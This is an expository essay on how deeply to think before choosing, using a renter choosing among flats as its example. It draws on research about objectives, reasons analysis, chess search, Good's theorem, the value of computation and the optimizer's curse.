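Some choices are hard even when there are only two options and the chooser has all the facts. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) give the example of Mr Green, who has a gain of $400,000 on an asset and can sell it this year or next. His other income is $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year. The ordinary tax takes 30 per cent of his other income and 15 per cent of the gain. A minimum tax takes 25 per cent of the combined amount above $100,000. Each year he pays whichever tax is larger.

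Selling this year costs Mr Green $160,000 in tax over the two years, and selling next year costs $155,000. He could easily notice that the ordinary tax takes 15 per cent of the gain in either year, conclude that the timing doesn't matter, and sell now, losing $5,000 because he ignored the minimum tax. He has only two options, so he needs to put together more of what he already knows rather than consider more options.

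Akerlof and colleagues assume that a person can combine only a limited number of facts at once. They don't call this a limit on depth, but following an option's consequences often consists of combining facts in just this way. If a conclusion depends on s facts and the person can combine L of them at a time, the smallest number of steps needed to reach it is

(s − 1)/(L − 1), rounded up.

Each step replaces up to L facts with one conclusion, so it reduces the number of things left to combine by at most L − 1. Mr Green's answer depends on eleven facts, counting each figure separately. He needs at least three steps if he can combine five facts at a time, and at least ten if he can combine only two.

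Experts may need fewer steps because they can treat several facts as one. Akerlof and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment in which William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Experts placed about 16 of 20 pieces correctly and novices about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, both groups placed only about 3 correctly, so the experts' advantage came from knowing the patterns.

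The theory also explains how shallow thinking can produce a consistent mistake. Akerlof and colleagues describe a man choosing between two suits, which he rates on five attributes. The first suit rates much higher on one attribute but lower on the other four, for a total of 28 against the second suit's 29. If he can compare only two ratings at a time, he may consistently pick the first suit, because its one large advantage is easier to see than the other's four smaller ones. The renter could choose the main-road flat in the same way, for its low rent and bright rooms. Adding more suits would only make it harder for the man to tell which is best, since he would have more ratings to combine.

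This mathematical theory comes from a draft paper. Its step count assumes that the person has every intermediate idea he might need and makes no mistakes, whereas a real Mr Green might make one at the seventh of ten steps. But the example shows that someone can think more deeply without considering more options.

### Novices and unfamiliar problems

Most of the evidence for depth comes from people who know their task well. Fire commanders and strong chess players don't need to consider many options because they tend to think of good ones early. They can also follow those options a long way because they have some idea how to judge the resulting situation. A beginner may not be able to think of good options early or judge where they lead.

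People seem to allow for this when a problem is new to them. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied over 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. The model that best matched people's behaviour looked only one move ahead and evaluated each move by whether it would bring the player closer to winning or block the opponent. In one experiment, 238 people predicted how games would turn out before playing them. The one-move model explained 81 per cent of the variation in their average predictions, compared with 65 per cent for a model that looked about five moves ahead and used a more refined score.

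The predictions were also reasonably accurate where the researchers could work out the result of perfect play. The one-move model examined about 1/500 as many positions as the deeper one, so looking only a little ahead is a sensible approach to a new game.

The renter is in a similar position. She has just arrived in the city and read her eight listings in whatever order the site showed them, so she has no reason to expect the first to be better than the eighth. A letting agent who has worked there for twenty years might well think of the right flat first, and could then spend the evening checking the lease.

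## The case for improving the criterion first

The letting agent has learned from twenty years of tenants which flats people are glad to live in. The renter has only an evening, but she could spend it improving how she scores flats, since her scoring caused most of her shortfall. People who favour improving the criterion first add that whatever else she does, she will use it to judge new listings and to decide which flats to examine more closely.

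Suppose fourteen things about a flat matter to her equally and vary independently from flat to flat. Her score measures seven of them perfectly and leaves out the other seven. The correlation between her score and true value is then √(7/14), or about 0.71. If scores and true values both follow bell curves, the flat with the highest score out of n has an expected true value of

60 + 10 × r × E(n),

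where r is the correlation and E(n) is, as before, the expected best of n flats in standard deviations above average. With eight flats, she can expect 70.1. If she adds the seven missing items to her score, she can expect 74.2 from the same eight flats. To get 74.2 with the old score, she would have to read 28 listings.

Remembering seven things she cares about may well take less time than reading twenty more listings. Adding the missing items helps less if they tend to correlate with the ones she already scores, because her score then measures them indirectly.

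### Stating objectives before looking at options

In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues that people usually tackle decisions in the wrong order. They identify their options first and then look for criteria to compare them, which he calls alternative-focused thinking. His method, value-focused thinking, starts with what the person cares about. He defines values as principles for judging how desirable any possible option or consequence would be, so people can state them before they have any options.

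Keeney expects that stating values will help people think of new options as well as rank existing ones. Writing about business decisions, Keeney (2021) calls each stated value a nudge because it prompts people to look for ways to achieve it. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) distinguishes fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake, from means objectives, which help people achieve the fundamental ones. Fundamental objectives mostly help people evaluate options, while means objectives help them think of new ones.

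If the renter writes down "sleep well", for instance, she can ask what would help, such as a bedroom facing the courtyard, a top-floor flat or thicker windows. She can search the listings for the first two. Thinking about thicker windows also gives her an option that no website lists, which is to offer to sign a longer lease on the main-road flat if the landlord replaces the windows.

Groups can use the same method. *Value-Focused Brainstorming* describes a procedure in which participants see the objectives first, then each think of options alone before the group discusses any, so that nobody fixates on someone else's suggestion. The paper's worked example, from public policy after the World Trade Center disaster, is finding better ways to evacuate people in an emergency.

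Keeney's order doesn't suit everyone, though. Baron's student realized that he wanted an easy course only when a friend described a hard one. A newcomer to a city may need to see a few flats before she can say what she wants, and then go back to her list.

### How much people leave out

Bond and colleagues tested whether people can list their own objectives. They asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in a decision, then to tick the relevant items on a longer master list. The students matched the items they had ticked to the ones they had written, which showed what they had left out.

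| Decision | People | Relevant objectives, on average | Left out until prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a business school (full-time students) | 62 | 13.6 | 7.6 (56%) |
| Choosing a business school (executive students) | 70 | 14.3 | 7.7 (54%) |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 7.9 (53%) |

The missing objectives often included important ones. In the first study, 71 per cent of the students had left out at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest. In the second, 35 per cent of the executives had left out the one they ranked first. The executives did the ranking a week later, when they were less likely to remember which objectives they had written themselves.

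The students in the third study were choosing an internship. They had a week to think, and the researchers reminded them to keep at it, but they still left out more than half of their objectives. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the objectives they had left out 6.8 on average and the ones they had listed 7.4.

Keeney found something similar when he interviewed 12 executives at Seagate, a maker of disc drives, about the aims of its new software company. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but each named only 14 on average. When Keeney showed the managers the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve.

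The proportions depend partly on how finely the researchers divided the master list. The internship list has separate entries for improving one's chances of full-time job offers, getting an offer from the same firm and enhancing one's résumé, and a student who forgot about her career prospects could miss all three. It's harder to explain in this way why a third of the executives left out their top objective.

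Bond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that leaving out objectives leads to worse decisions. They cite a 1998 study by Nutt in which organizations that used more criteria made better decisions. That study has the same weakness as his work on the number of options, since better managers may both use more criteria and make better decisions.

Their third study also suggests that more time alone won't fix the list. A follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), tested several kinds of help. People listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of categories to think about, or when the researchers warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Sample objectives, or a challenge without the warning, helped less. So the renter would probably do better to ask herself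 about money, health, neighbours and travel in turn than to look at her five points for another hour.

### Search and knowledge in chess programs

Programmers can change how a chess program scores positions without changing how it searches, which is hard to do with people. In 2018, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the results of 1,000 games between their program AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions per second and scored them with a largely handwritten formula. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 per second and scored them with a neural network that had learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

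AlphaZero therefore did better while examining a thousandth as many positions, though its lead was modest, at 57 per cent of the points. It didn't necessarily do less computing, because its network needed far more calculation per position and ran on specialised chips. AlphaZero also used the network to select which moves to examine, so some of its advantage came from better-directed search.

A change to Stockfish itself makes a cleaner comparison. In 2020, its developers added a small neural network to score positions. The program then examined fewer positions per second but gained roughly 90 rating points in the developers' test games.

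In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind described a chess network in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's replies. It reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was lower, at about 2,300, compared with about 2,700 for Stockfish with a twentieth of a second for each evaluation.

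The network's skill comes from search that another program had already done. Ruoss and colleagues trained it on about 15 billion evaluations of moves, and Stockfish searched for a twentieth of a second to produce each one. Done one at a time, those evaluations would take about 24 years. AlphaZero's network also learned from search. In training, AlphaZero explored 800 simulated continuations before each move in 44 million games, more than a trillion continuations in total, and the network learned to predict which moves the search would favour and who would win.

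Such a network may also look ahead internally. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied one from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In a selected set of puzzles, they used the network's internal activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

Networks that play without explicit search have since become more efficient. Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers reported later in 2024 that theirs matched the earlier grandmaster-level networks with about a thirtieth of the computation. But search still adds strength. John Schultz and colleagues at DeepMind found in a 2025 paper that a language model trained on board games played chess much better when it could also search. Stockfish, which combines very fast search with a neural network that its developers trained largely on data from Leela, still led the main computer rating lists in 2025 and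 into 2026.

Chess therefore supports improving the criterion, but it doesn't show that a good criterion can replace search, since search produced the criterion. Chess programs also learn from millions of games with clear results, whereas the renter moves only every few years.

### When giving reasons makes the criterion worse

The main objection to working on the criterion is that thinking about it can make it worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams. Before giving their ratings, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated choice. The students who hadn't analysed their reasons agreed fairly well with trained tasters (their rankings had a correlation of 0.55), but the correlation was only 0.11 for those who had.

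In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, others evaluated every attribute of every course, and a third group did neither. The study used the ratings of students who had taken the courses as expert opinion. The first two groups' choices agreed less with those ratings than the third group's did.

Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who analyse their reasons may focus on the wrong criteria. They suggest that people who evaluate many attributes may instead find something good and something bad about every option, which moves their ratings closer together and makes the options harder to tell apart. The second explanation is awkward for Keeney, because a longer list of objectives could have the same effect.

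*Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) explains the first problem in more detail. People often can't say exactly why they like something, so they give reasons that come to mind easily and sound plausible. Someone who likes a Monet may find it easier to say that a haystack is a boring subject than to explain the painting's appeal. She then adopts the opinion that her reasons imply, at least for a while.

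They also acknowledge that people in the earlier studies who disagreed with the experts about jam hadn't necessarily made a mistake. So they let people judge their own choices. Forty-three women looked at two art posters and three humorous ones, and about half wrote down why they liked or disliked each. All the women then chose a poster to take home. Among those who hadn't given reasons, 95 per cent took an art poster, compared with 64 per cent of those who had. When the researchers telephoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

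The written reasons fit the proposed mechanism. The women who gave reasons listed about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although women who gave no reasons didn't much like those posters. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also closely matched her later ratings.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* offers two other explanations for the jam result. The students may have felt pressure to make their ratings consistent with their reasons. Most of them tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions, so they may have mixed up the tastes or forgotten them. In an early version of the experiment, five students gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

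Neither explanation works as well for the posters. The women could see the posters while they wrote, and they believed nobody would read their reasons. They rated the posters anonymously and chose one while alone in the room. The study was small, though, and the difference in choices rests on nine women who took a humorous poster, eight of whom had given reasons.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends on the task. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) asked basketball fans to predict the results of real games, which avoids relying on expert taste, and those who analysed their reasons did worse. John McMackin and Paul Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements but better at estimating uncertain facts. Hodges, in *Reasons for the Referent*, describes two studies of people comparing two candidates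 or courses. People tend to give too much weight to the features that only the second option has, but they did so less after listing reasons for their opinions of both.

Knowledge seems to help too. In the poster study, giving reasons reduced satisfaction mainly among women who had taken few art courses, though the evidence for that difference was weak. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so the reasons they think of are less likely to conflict with their first reaction. They add that people can probably explain quite well why they like something like a can opener.

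A renter choosing a flat can safely reason about the rent and her commute, but she may not know why one living room appeals to her more than another. If she makes herself explain the preference, she may mention the bright photographs and then give them more weight than they deserve.

The evidence on missing objectives has the same problem. Bond and colleagues counted an objective as important if a student said so after seeing it on a list, but Wilson's experiments show that people can endorse a plausible reason that has little to do with what will please them later. A student may have ticked "allows me to meet interesting people" because it sounded sensible. To find out whether it mattered, the researchers would have had to ask her after the internship.

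Before she signs a lease, the renter can get this kind of evidence from her own experience as well as from her friends' regrets. Bond and colleagues recommend trying an option out where possible, and a week's sublet on the main road would show her how well she sleeps there.

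## The case for thinking until the cost exceeds the benefit

The renter could learn a lot about how she would sleep on the main road by subletting there for a week, but she would have to pay for it and might lose the side-street flat in the meantime. Theorists who work with the value of computation say she should weigh every use of her time this way, and that her thinking is deep enough once no further step is worth the time, money or risk it involves.

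Their starting point is a theorem about the case in which finding something out costs nothing.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, which is the average value of her possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Skyrms notes in *The Value of Knowledge* that Leonard Savage had proved a form of this result in 1954 and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.

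Suppose the main-road flat is worth 90 to the renter if the bar downstairs closes at ten and 50 if it stays open until three, and she thinks these equally likely. The side-street flat is worth 75 either way. If she chooses now, she should take the side-street flat, because the other averages only 70. If she asks a former tenant first, she will take the main-road flat if the bar closes at ten and the side-street flat if it doesn't, so she can expect (90 + 75)/2 = 82.5, which is 7.5 points more than if she chooses now.

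Good's proof shows that this gain can be zero but never negative:

1. Without asking, the renter would choose some flat, which we can call her default.
2. She can still choose the default after any answer. If she always did, she would do exactly as well on average as if she hadn't asked.
3. After each answer, she chooses the flat that now looks best. By her own estimate, it is at least as good as the default.
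4. Since this holds for every answer, it also holds for the average over all of them.

She gains if some possible answer would make her drop the default for something better. In symbols, where e stands for a possible answer and a for an option,

Σ P(e) · max EU(a given e) ≥ max Σ P(e) · EU(a given e).

On the left she chooses after hearing the answer, and on the right she chooses before hearing it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government setting taxes. If the government can pick the best tax regime for each state, total income will be at least as high as under the best single regime for the whole country.

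The information doesn't have to be reliable to be useful. Ahmed and Salow describe someone who hears a free tip before deciding whether to bet a dollar on a racehorse at even odds. Suppose she thinks the horse has a 60 per cent chance if the tipster predicts a win and 30 per cent if he predicts a loss, and he predicts a win a third of the time. Without the tip she wouldn't bet, since the horse's overall chance is 40 per cent. With it, she bets only after a predicted win and gains about 7 cents on average. If a predicted win raised the horse's chance to only 45 per cent, she would ignore the tip and lose nothing. Listening would hurt her only if she followed the tip anyway.

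### What the proof assumes

The information has to be free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities, and gathering it must not change the facts. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is.

The agent also has to know that she will respond rationally to what she learns, revising her probabilities by the standard rule and then choosing the best option. Someone who expects to misread the evidence, or to read it correctly and choose the worst option anyway, may do better not to look. Ahmed and Salow cite John Geanakoplos, who showed in 1989 that the theorem can fail for people who take signals at face value, forget things or think wishfully.

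*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the proof to evidence that only makes a claim more or less likely. But Ahmed and Salow argue that the agent has to be able to tell what evidence she has received, and that this isn't always possible. In their example, she glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. She can narrow its position down to three neighbouring directions, with the true one in the middle, but can't tell which of the three is right. If the hand points to an odd number, the other two are even, so she thinks the number is probably even. The reverse happens if it points to an even number, so if she bets on odd or even after the glance, she will bet on the wrong one. Philosophers disagree about whether a glance works like this.

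Finally, the proof assumes a decision theory like Savage's, in which the value of an act depends on what it would cause. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, in which that value also depends on what the act would be evidence of. An agent who follows that theory may refuse free information because of what her later choice would indicate.

### When the information is one's own thinking

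A person who thinks something through gets no new information from outside. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, as if she already knew everything she could work out, so it is hard to explain within the theory why thinking would help her.

*I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) illustrates the problem with a secret number locked in a safe that has a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the number is worth a million dollars. By the usual calculation, the first 20 digits of the combination are worth nothing, because they don't make any candidate for the secret number more likely. But people would pay for them, because they reduce the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million.

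Halpern and Pass deal with this by letting the chooser be uncertain about mathematical facts. Suppose she wins $1,000 for correctly saying whether a large number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. She may sensibly pass, even though the answer follows from arithmetic she knows.

Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds for pure thinking if the thinker trusts her future opinion. Suppose the renter now expects a flat to be worth 8. If she trusts her future opinion, she must value the flat at 12 on the supposition that an hour's thought will leave her estimate at 12. The same goes for any other figure she might reach, so her possible later estimates must average 8. If she knows that imagining the winter always makes her gloomier about a flat, she should either lower her estimate now or distrust the exercise. Ulysses didn't trust his future opinion. He expected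 the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks were safe, so he made sure in advance that he couldn't act on that belief.

The thinking as a whole must also do no harm, and it must be certain to end in a choice. If the renter could always think a little longer, and always did, she would never rent a flat, even though each delay would seem harmless.

### The value of a computation

Thinking takes time, and the loss from that delay has to be subtracted from the benefit. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) divides the value of a computation into two parts. The "object-related value" is what the chooser gains from knowing more about the problem, and the "inference-related value" is what she loses by computing, mostly through delay. The "comprehensive value" combines the two.

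Horvitz's example is a computer system in an intensive-care unit that has to decide whether to give a patient an expensive treatment. The longer it computes, the more precisely it can estimate the probability that the patient has the condition in question, but meanwhile the patient is gasping for breath. The comprehensive value therefore rises, peaks and then falls, even though the estimate keeps improving. If the patient suddenly gets worse, the system should switch to a rougher method that gives a usable answer sooner.

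The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same idea to single steps of thinking. On their approach, the value of a computation is

(expected value of the option chosen after it) − (expected value of the option chosen without it) − (cost).

A computation that can't change the choice is therefore worth nothing, however much the chooser learns from it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, give an example in which the value of a computation depends on the other options. The first option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the value of the third is known. If the third is worth 0, the chooser would currently take the second. Checking the second gains her nothing, because she would take it even if it were worth only 0.25, while checking the first gains her 0.25 on average. If the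 third is worth 1, checking the first still gains her 0.25 on average, but checking the second gains her 0.375, so she should start with the second.

### Two flats and an unreliable check

The same formula shows what happens when the check is unreliable. Suppose the renter has narrowed her choice to two flats, scored on a new scale. Flat A is worth 10 for certain. She expects flat B to be worth 8, with a standard deviation of 4, so B has a 31 per cent chance of beating A. If she has to choose now, she takes A.

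An exact check of B would be worth 0.79 points. In 31 per cent of cases she would switch to B and gain about 2.6 points on average, and in the rest the check would confirm that A is better and gain her nothing.

Now suppose the check gives B a rating equal to its true value plus a random error with standard deviation e. A *calibrated deliberator* discounts the rating for its known unreliability before choosing. Her best estimate of B is

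8 + (rating − 8) × 16/(16 + e²).

If e is 4, she moves halfway from 8 to the rating. If e is 12, she moves only a tenth of the way, so she prefers B only if the rating is above 28. A *face-value deliberator* treats the rating as B's true value and takes B whenever the rating is above 10.

To calculate what each gains, let t = √(16 + e²), which is the standard deviation of the ratings, and s = 16/t, which is the standard deviation of the calibrated estimates. With φ and Φ again standing for the height of the bell curve and the chance of falling below a point, the gains before any cost are

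calibrated: s · φ(2/s) − 2 · [1 − Φ(2/s)]

face-value: s · φ(2/t) − 2 · [1 − Φ(2/t)]

The 2 is A's lead over B.

| Standard deviation of the error | Rating at which the calibrated deliberator switches to B | Her gain | Rating at which the face-value deliberator switches to B | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.79 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 28 | 0.03 | 10 | −0.38 |

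The face-value deliberator loses very little by trusting the rating when the error is the smaller one. With the larger error, she takes B 44 per cent of the time. She then expects B to be worth 19.4 on average, but it is worth only 9.1, so she would have done better with A. The calibrated deliberator takes B only 6 per cent of the time and gains slightly. A face-value deliberator would do better to skip the check once the standard deviation of the check's error exceeds about 6.6.

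Thinking with a weak criterion is therefore nearly worthless to someone who discounts the criterion and harmful to someone who trusts it. This is consistent with Good's theorem, because the deliberator who takes ratings at face value breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. If asked beforehand what B would probably be worth if its rating came out at 28, she should say 10, but once she sees the rating she will believe 28. If she knows this about herself, she has the same reason to refuse the check that Ulysses had to distrust the song. The damage can be greater when there are many unreliable ratings to choose from, as the next section explains.

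The other two faults in a criterion, bias and coarseness, have different effects. Suppose the check has no random error but always rates B 4 points too high. A calibrated deliberator who knows this subtracts the 4 points and gains the full 0.79, while a face-value deliberator gains only 0.03. Coarseness may do no harm. A check that shows only whether B is worth more than 10 is as useful as an exact one, because the deliberator doesn't need to know anything else. If the check shows only whether B is worth more than 8, she gains 0.60.

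These figures also allow a comparison between checking another flat and improving the check. Suppose the renter's only check has an error of 12. Using it on a third flat, with the same prospects as B, would add another 0.03. Reducing the error to 4 would add 0.37, so she should improve the check first if the two take similar effort. After that, checking the third flat would add about 0.35. The same person can therefore have good reason to improve the criterion early in the evening and to consider more options later.

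### Looking one step ahead

To value a computation properly, the renter would have to consider everything she might think about afterwards, since one result can make another check worthwhile. Russell and Wefald simplified the problem by assuming that each computation would be the last before she acts. Under this *single-step assumption*, she continues only if one more computation would be worth doing on its own.

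Following the rule can make her stop too soon. Suppose she can repeat the check as often as she likes, with an independent error of 12 each time, and each check costs 0.04. One check is worth 0.03, so under the rule she takes A without checking. But two checks are worth 0.10 and cost 0.08, and five are worth 0.27 and cost 0.20. A single rating has to exceed 28 to change her mind, but the average of two only has to exceed 19, which is about twice as likely.

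Hay and colleagues proved that the rule errs only by stopping too early, because whenever it calls for another computation, the best possible policy does too. They also proved that, on average, the best policy uses no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the renter, this average is at most 0.79/0.04, or about 20 checks, though she may occasionally need more if the ratings keep the two flats close.

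*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses similar limits to train programs to decide what to compute. Before its cost is subtracted, a computation's value lies between its single-step value and the value of perfect information. For the renter's rough check, those limits are 0.03 and 0.79, which are too far apart to settle much by themselves. The training method therefore learns from experience how to estimate the value between them.

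The single-step rule can still work well in practice. Russell and Wefald's 1989 paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called the assumption "untenable in general" but used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program chose whichever search step it estimated to be most useful. It soundly beat a program that used a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about what to examine.

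Choosing what to examine also takes effort. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) points out that even estimating the probability that a computation will finish in time may require a lot of computation. A later section discusses this problem.

### How people spend their thinking time

If people stop thinking when it no longer seems worth the effort, they may look biased. Halpern and Pass describe two people who start with slightly different opinions and are offered the same evidence in the same order, first for one side and then stronger evidence for the other. Each stops listening once she feels sure enough. The one who leaned towards the first side may stop early, while the other keeps listening and becomes convinced of the opposite. Both have weighed the benefit of more evidence against the effort, yet they end up further apart than they began.

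Halpern and Pass explain attachment to the status quo in a similar way. In a study of health plans at Harvard, older professors who already had a plan switched to a new one less often than new professors chose it. Someone reasonably happy with her plan may decide that analysing the alternatives isn't worth the effort. In their model, a sensible person could behave like this, but the professors may have had other reasons for keeping their plans.

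Online chess allows a more direct test, because the sites record how long players spend on each move. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 519 million moves from 12.49 million games on Lichess. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move twice, once after a very shallow search and once after a much deeper one. They estimated the benefit of thinking as how much the second move improved the player's chance of winning compared with the first, according to the deeper search. If both searches led to the same move, the benefit was zero.

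At all eleven time limits studied, players thought longer when the benefit was greater. In ten-minute games, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on a move when deeper search improved their winning chances by 40 percentage points than when it made no difference. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds.

Stronger players matched their thinking time to its benefit more closely, but Russek and colleagues call this effect modest. It could have been an artifact if Stockfish's shallow choices resembled the first ideas of strong players more than those of weak ones. To check, the researchers replaced those choices with the choices of a program trained to imitate weaker players, and the pattern remained. Within a single player's game, thinking time and benefit typically correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

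A player can't know in advance whether thinking will change her move, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similar and their values are uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players also thought longer in positions where the deeper search only confirmed the first choice but could easily have overturned it, as someone guided by the value of computation should. However, the researchers estimated the uncertainty from the results of the deep search, which the players couldn't have done.

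The study also measured the cost of time by how often players won with different amounts left on the clock. Losing a few seconds mattered more when little time remained, and each further second spent on a move tended to cost more than the last. Given these costs, players should spend more time on a move as the benefit of thinking grows, but by smaller and smaller amounts, and they did. The best policy would also have them speed up as their time runs down, but they were slowest in the middle of the game.

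The results don't show that players weigh benefits against costs in their heads. People generally take longer over harder choices, which could explain part of the pattern, though Russek and colleagues argue that it explains the differences between time limits less well. They also treat the deep search as correct and assume that thinking would lead the player to its answer. A player who judges positions badly could spend those extra 6.7 seconds and still choose the wrong move, but Russek and colleagues would count the time as well spent.

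## The case for limiting search when the criterion is weak

In the two-flat example, a renter who took a poor rating at face value was worse off for having asked for it. She can lose more when she rates many flats, because the flat with the highest score has usually been overrated. People who favour limiting search conclude that someone with a weak criterion should stop adding options early. Some add that she shouldn't always take the option with the highest score.

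### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. It defines an option's true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting study when the full calculation would cost millions. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than that estimate.

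In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets zero. With ten options, she expects 1.54 and still gets zero. These figures match the earlier table for the best of n flats, where seeing more flats got the renter a better one. Here, considering more options only increases the average error in the highest estimate.

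Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the general proof, which takes four steps:

1. The option she picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option.
2. Its true value is no higher than that of the truly best option.
3. So her pick's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own.
4. The best option's estimate is unbiased, so on average that excess is zero. The average excess for her pick is therefore zero or more.

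*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) suggests that this is why the checkout queue you choose tends to be slower than you expected, and why second dates are less exciting than first ones.

The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If the three options have true values one unit apart, the chooser picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and her expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are two units apart, she picks the best one 92 per cent of the time and her expected disappointment is 0.21. The original paper gave the disappointments as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) fixed.

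Shared errors also weaken it. Rival plans for developing an oil field may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but the error doesn't favor any one of them.

Disappointment isn't the same as a bad choice, though. Suppose flats differ in true value with a standard deviation of 1, an average flat counts as zero, and the renter's score has an independent error with a standard deviation of e. If both follow bell curves, the winner of n flats has an expected score of E(n) × √(1 + e²) and an expected true value of E(n)/√(1 + e²). For a very weak criterion, with e = 3, this gives:

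| Flats compared | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.49 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.79 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.03 | 9.2 |

Going from ten flats to a hundred still improves her choice, but only by 0.3, while her disappointment grows by 2.8. So the optimizer's curse alone doesn't show that considering more options leads to worse choices.

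A weak criterion does give the renter a reason to stop sooner, because reading listings takes effort. The effort assumed earlier equals 0.1 units of value per listing on this scale. At that level, a renter with a perfect criterion should plan to read six listings. A renter with this weak criterion should plan to read two, because a third would add only 0.09 units.

The face-value deliberator does much worse if she decides after each listing whether to read another. Her scores vary far more than the flats do, so she believes that some flat must be wonderful. She calculates that she should hold out for a score of 4.6, which only 7 per cent of flats reach. She reads 14 listings on average and ends up with a flat worth 0.6, or −0.8 after the deduction for effort. Taking the first flat she read about would have left her at −0.1. A calibrated deliberator would take almost any flat that looked better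 than average, and would read two or three listings.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate before comparing them, as the calibrated deliberator did with her rating of flat B. The name for this is *shrinkage*, because it pulls each estimate towards the average of its class. On the scale used here, the adjusted estimate is

score/(1 + e²).

If e is 3, the renter keeps a tenth of each score, so a winning score of 4.9 becomes 0.49, which is what the flat is worth on average. Each adjusted estimate is the flat's expected true value given everything she knows, so it is right on average whichever flat she picks. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from the following year, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the average and spread of the whole class help determine how far to adjust each estimate.

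When all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage leaves the order of the flats unchanged, so the renter still picks the one with the highest score. She can use the shrunken scores to judge what to expect, when to stop searching and whether to prefer her current home. When some scores are less reliable than others, shrinkage can also change which flat she picks.

Suppose she has visited ten flats and scored them with an error of only 0.5. The one she scores highest is worth 1.38 on average. She then adds ten flats that she knows only from their listings. The next table shows what her choice from all twenty is worth, depending on how large her errors are on the new ones.

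| Error in the ten added scores | Face-value choice | Calibrated choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.38 |

The face-value deliberator gains from doubling the number of flats she considers if she scores the extra ones fairly well. Once the error in those scores rises a little above 1, she would do better without the extra flats. With an error of 5, one of them gets the highest score about 99 per cent of the time. She expects it to be worth about 8, but it is worth about 0.3, which is slightly better than average. She would have chosen a very good flat from the original set.

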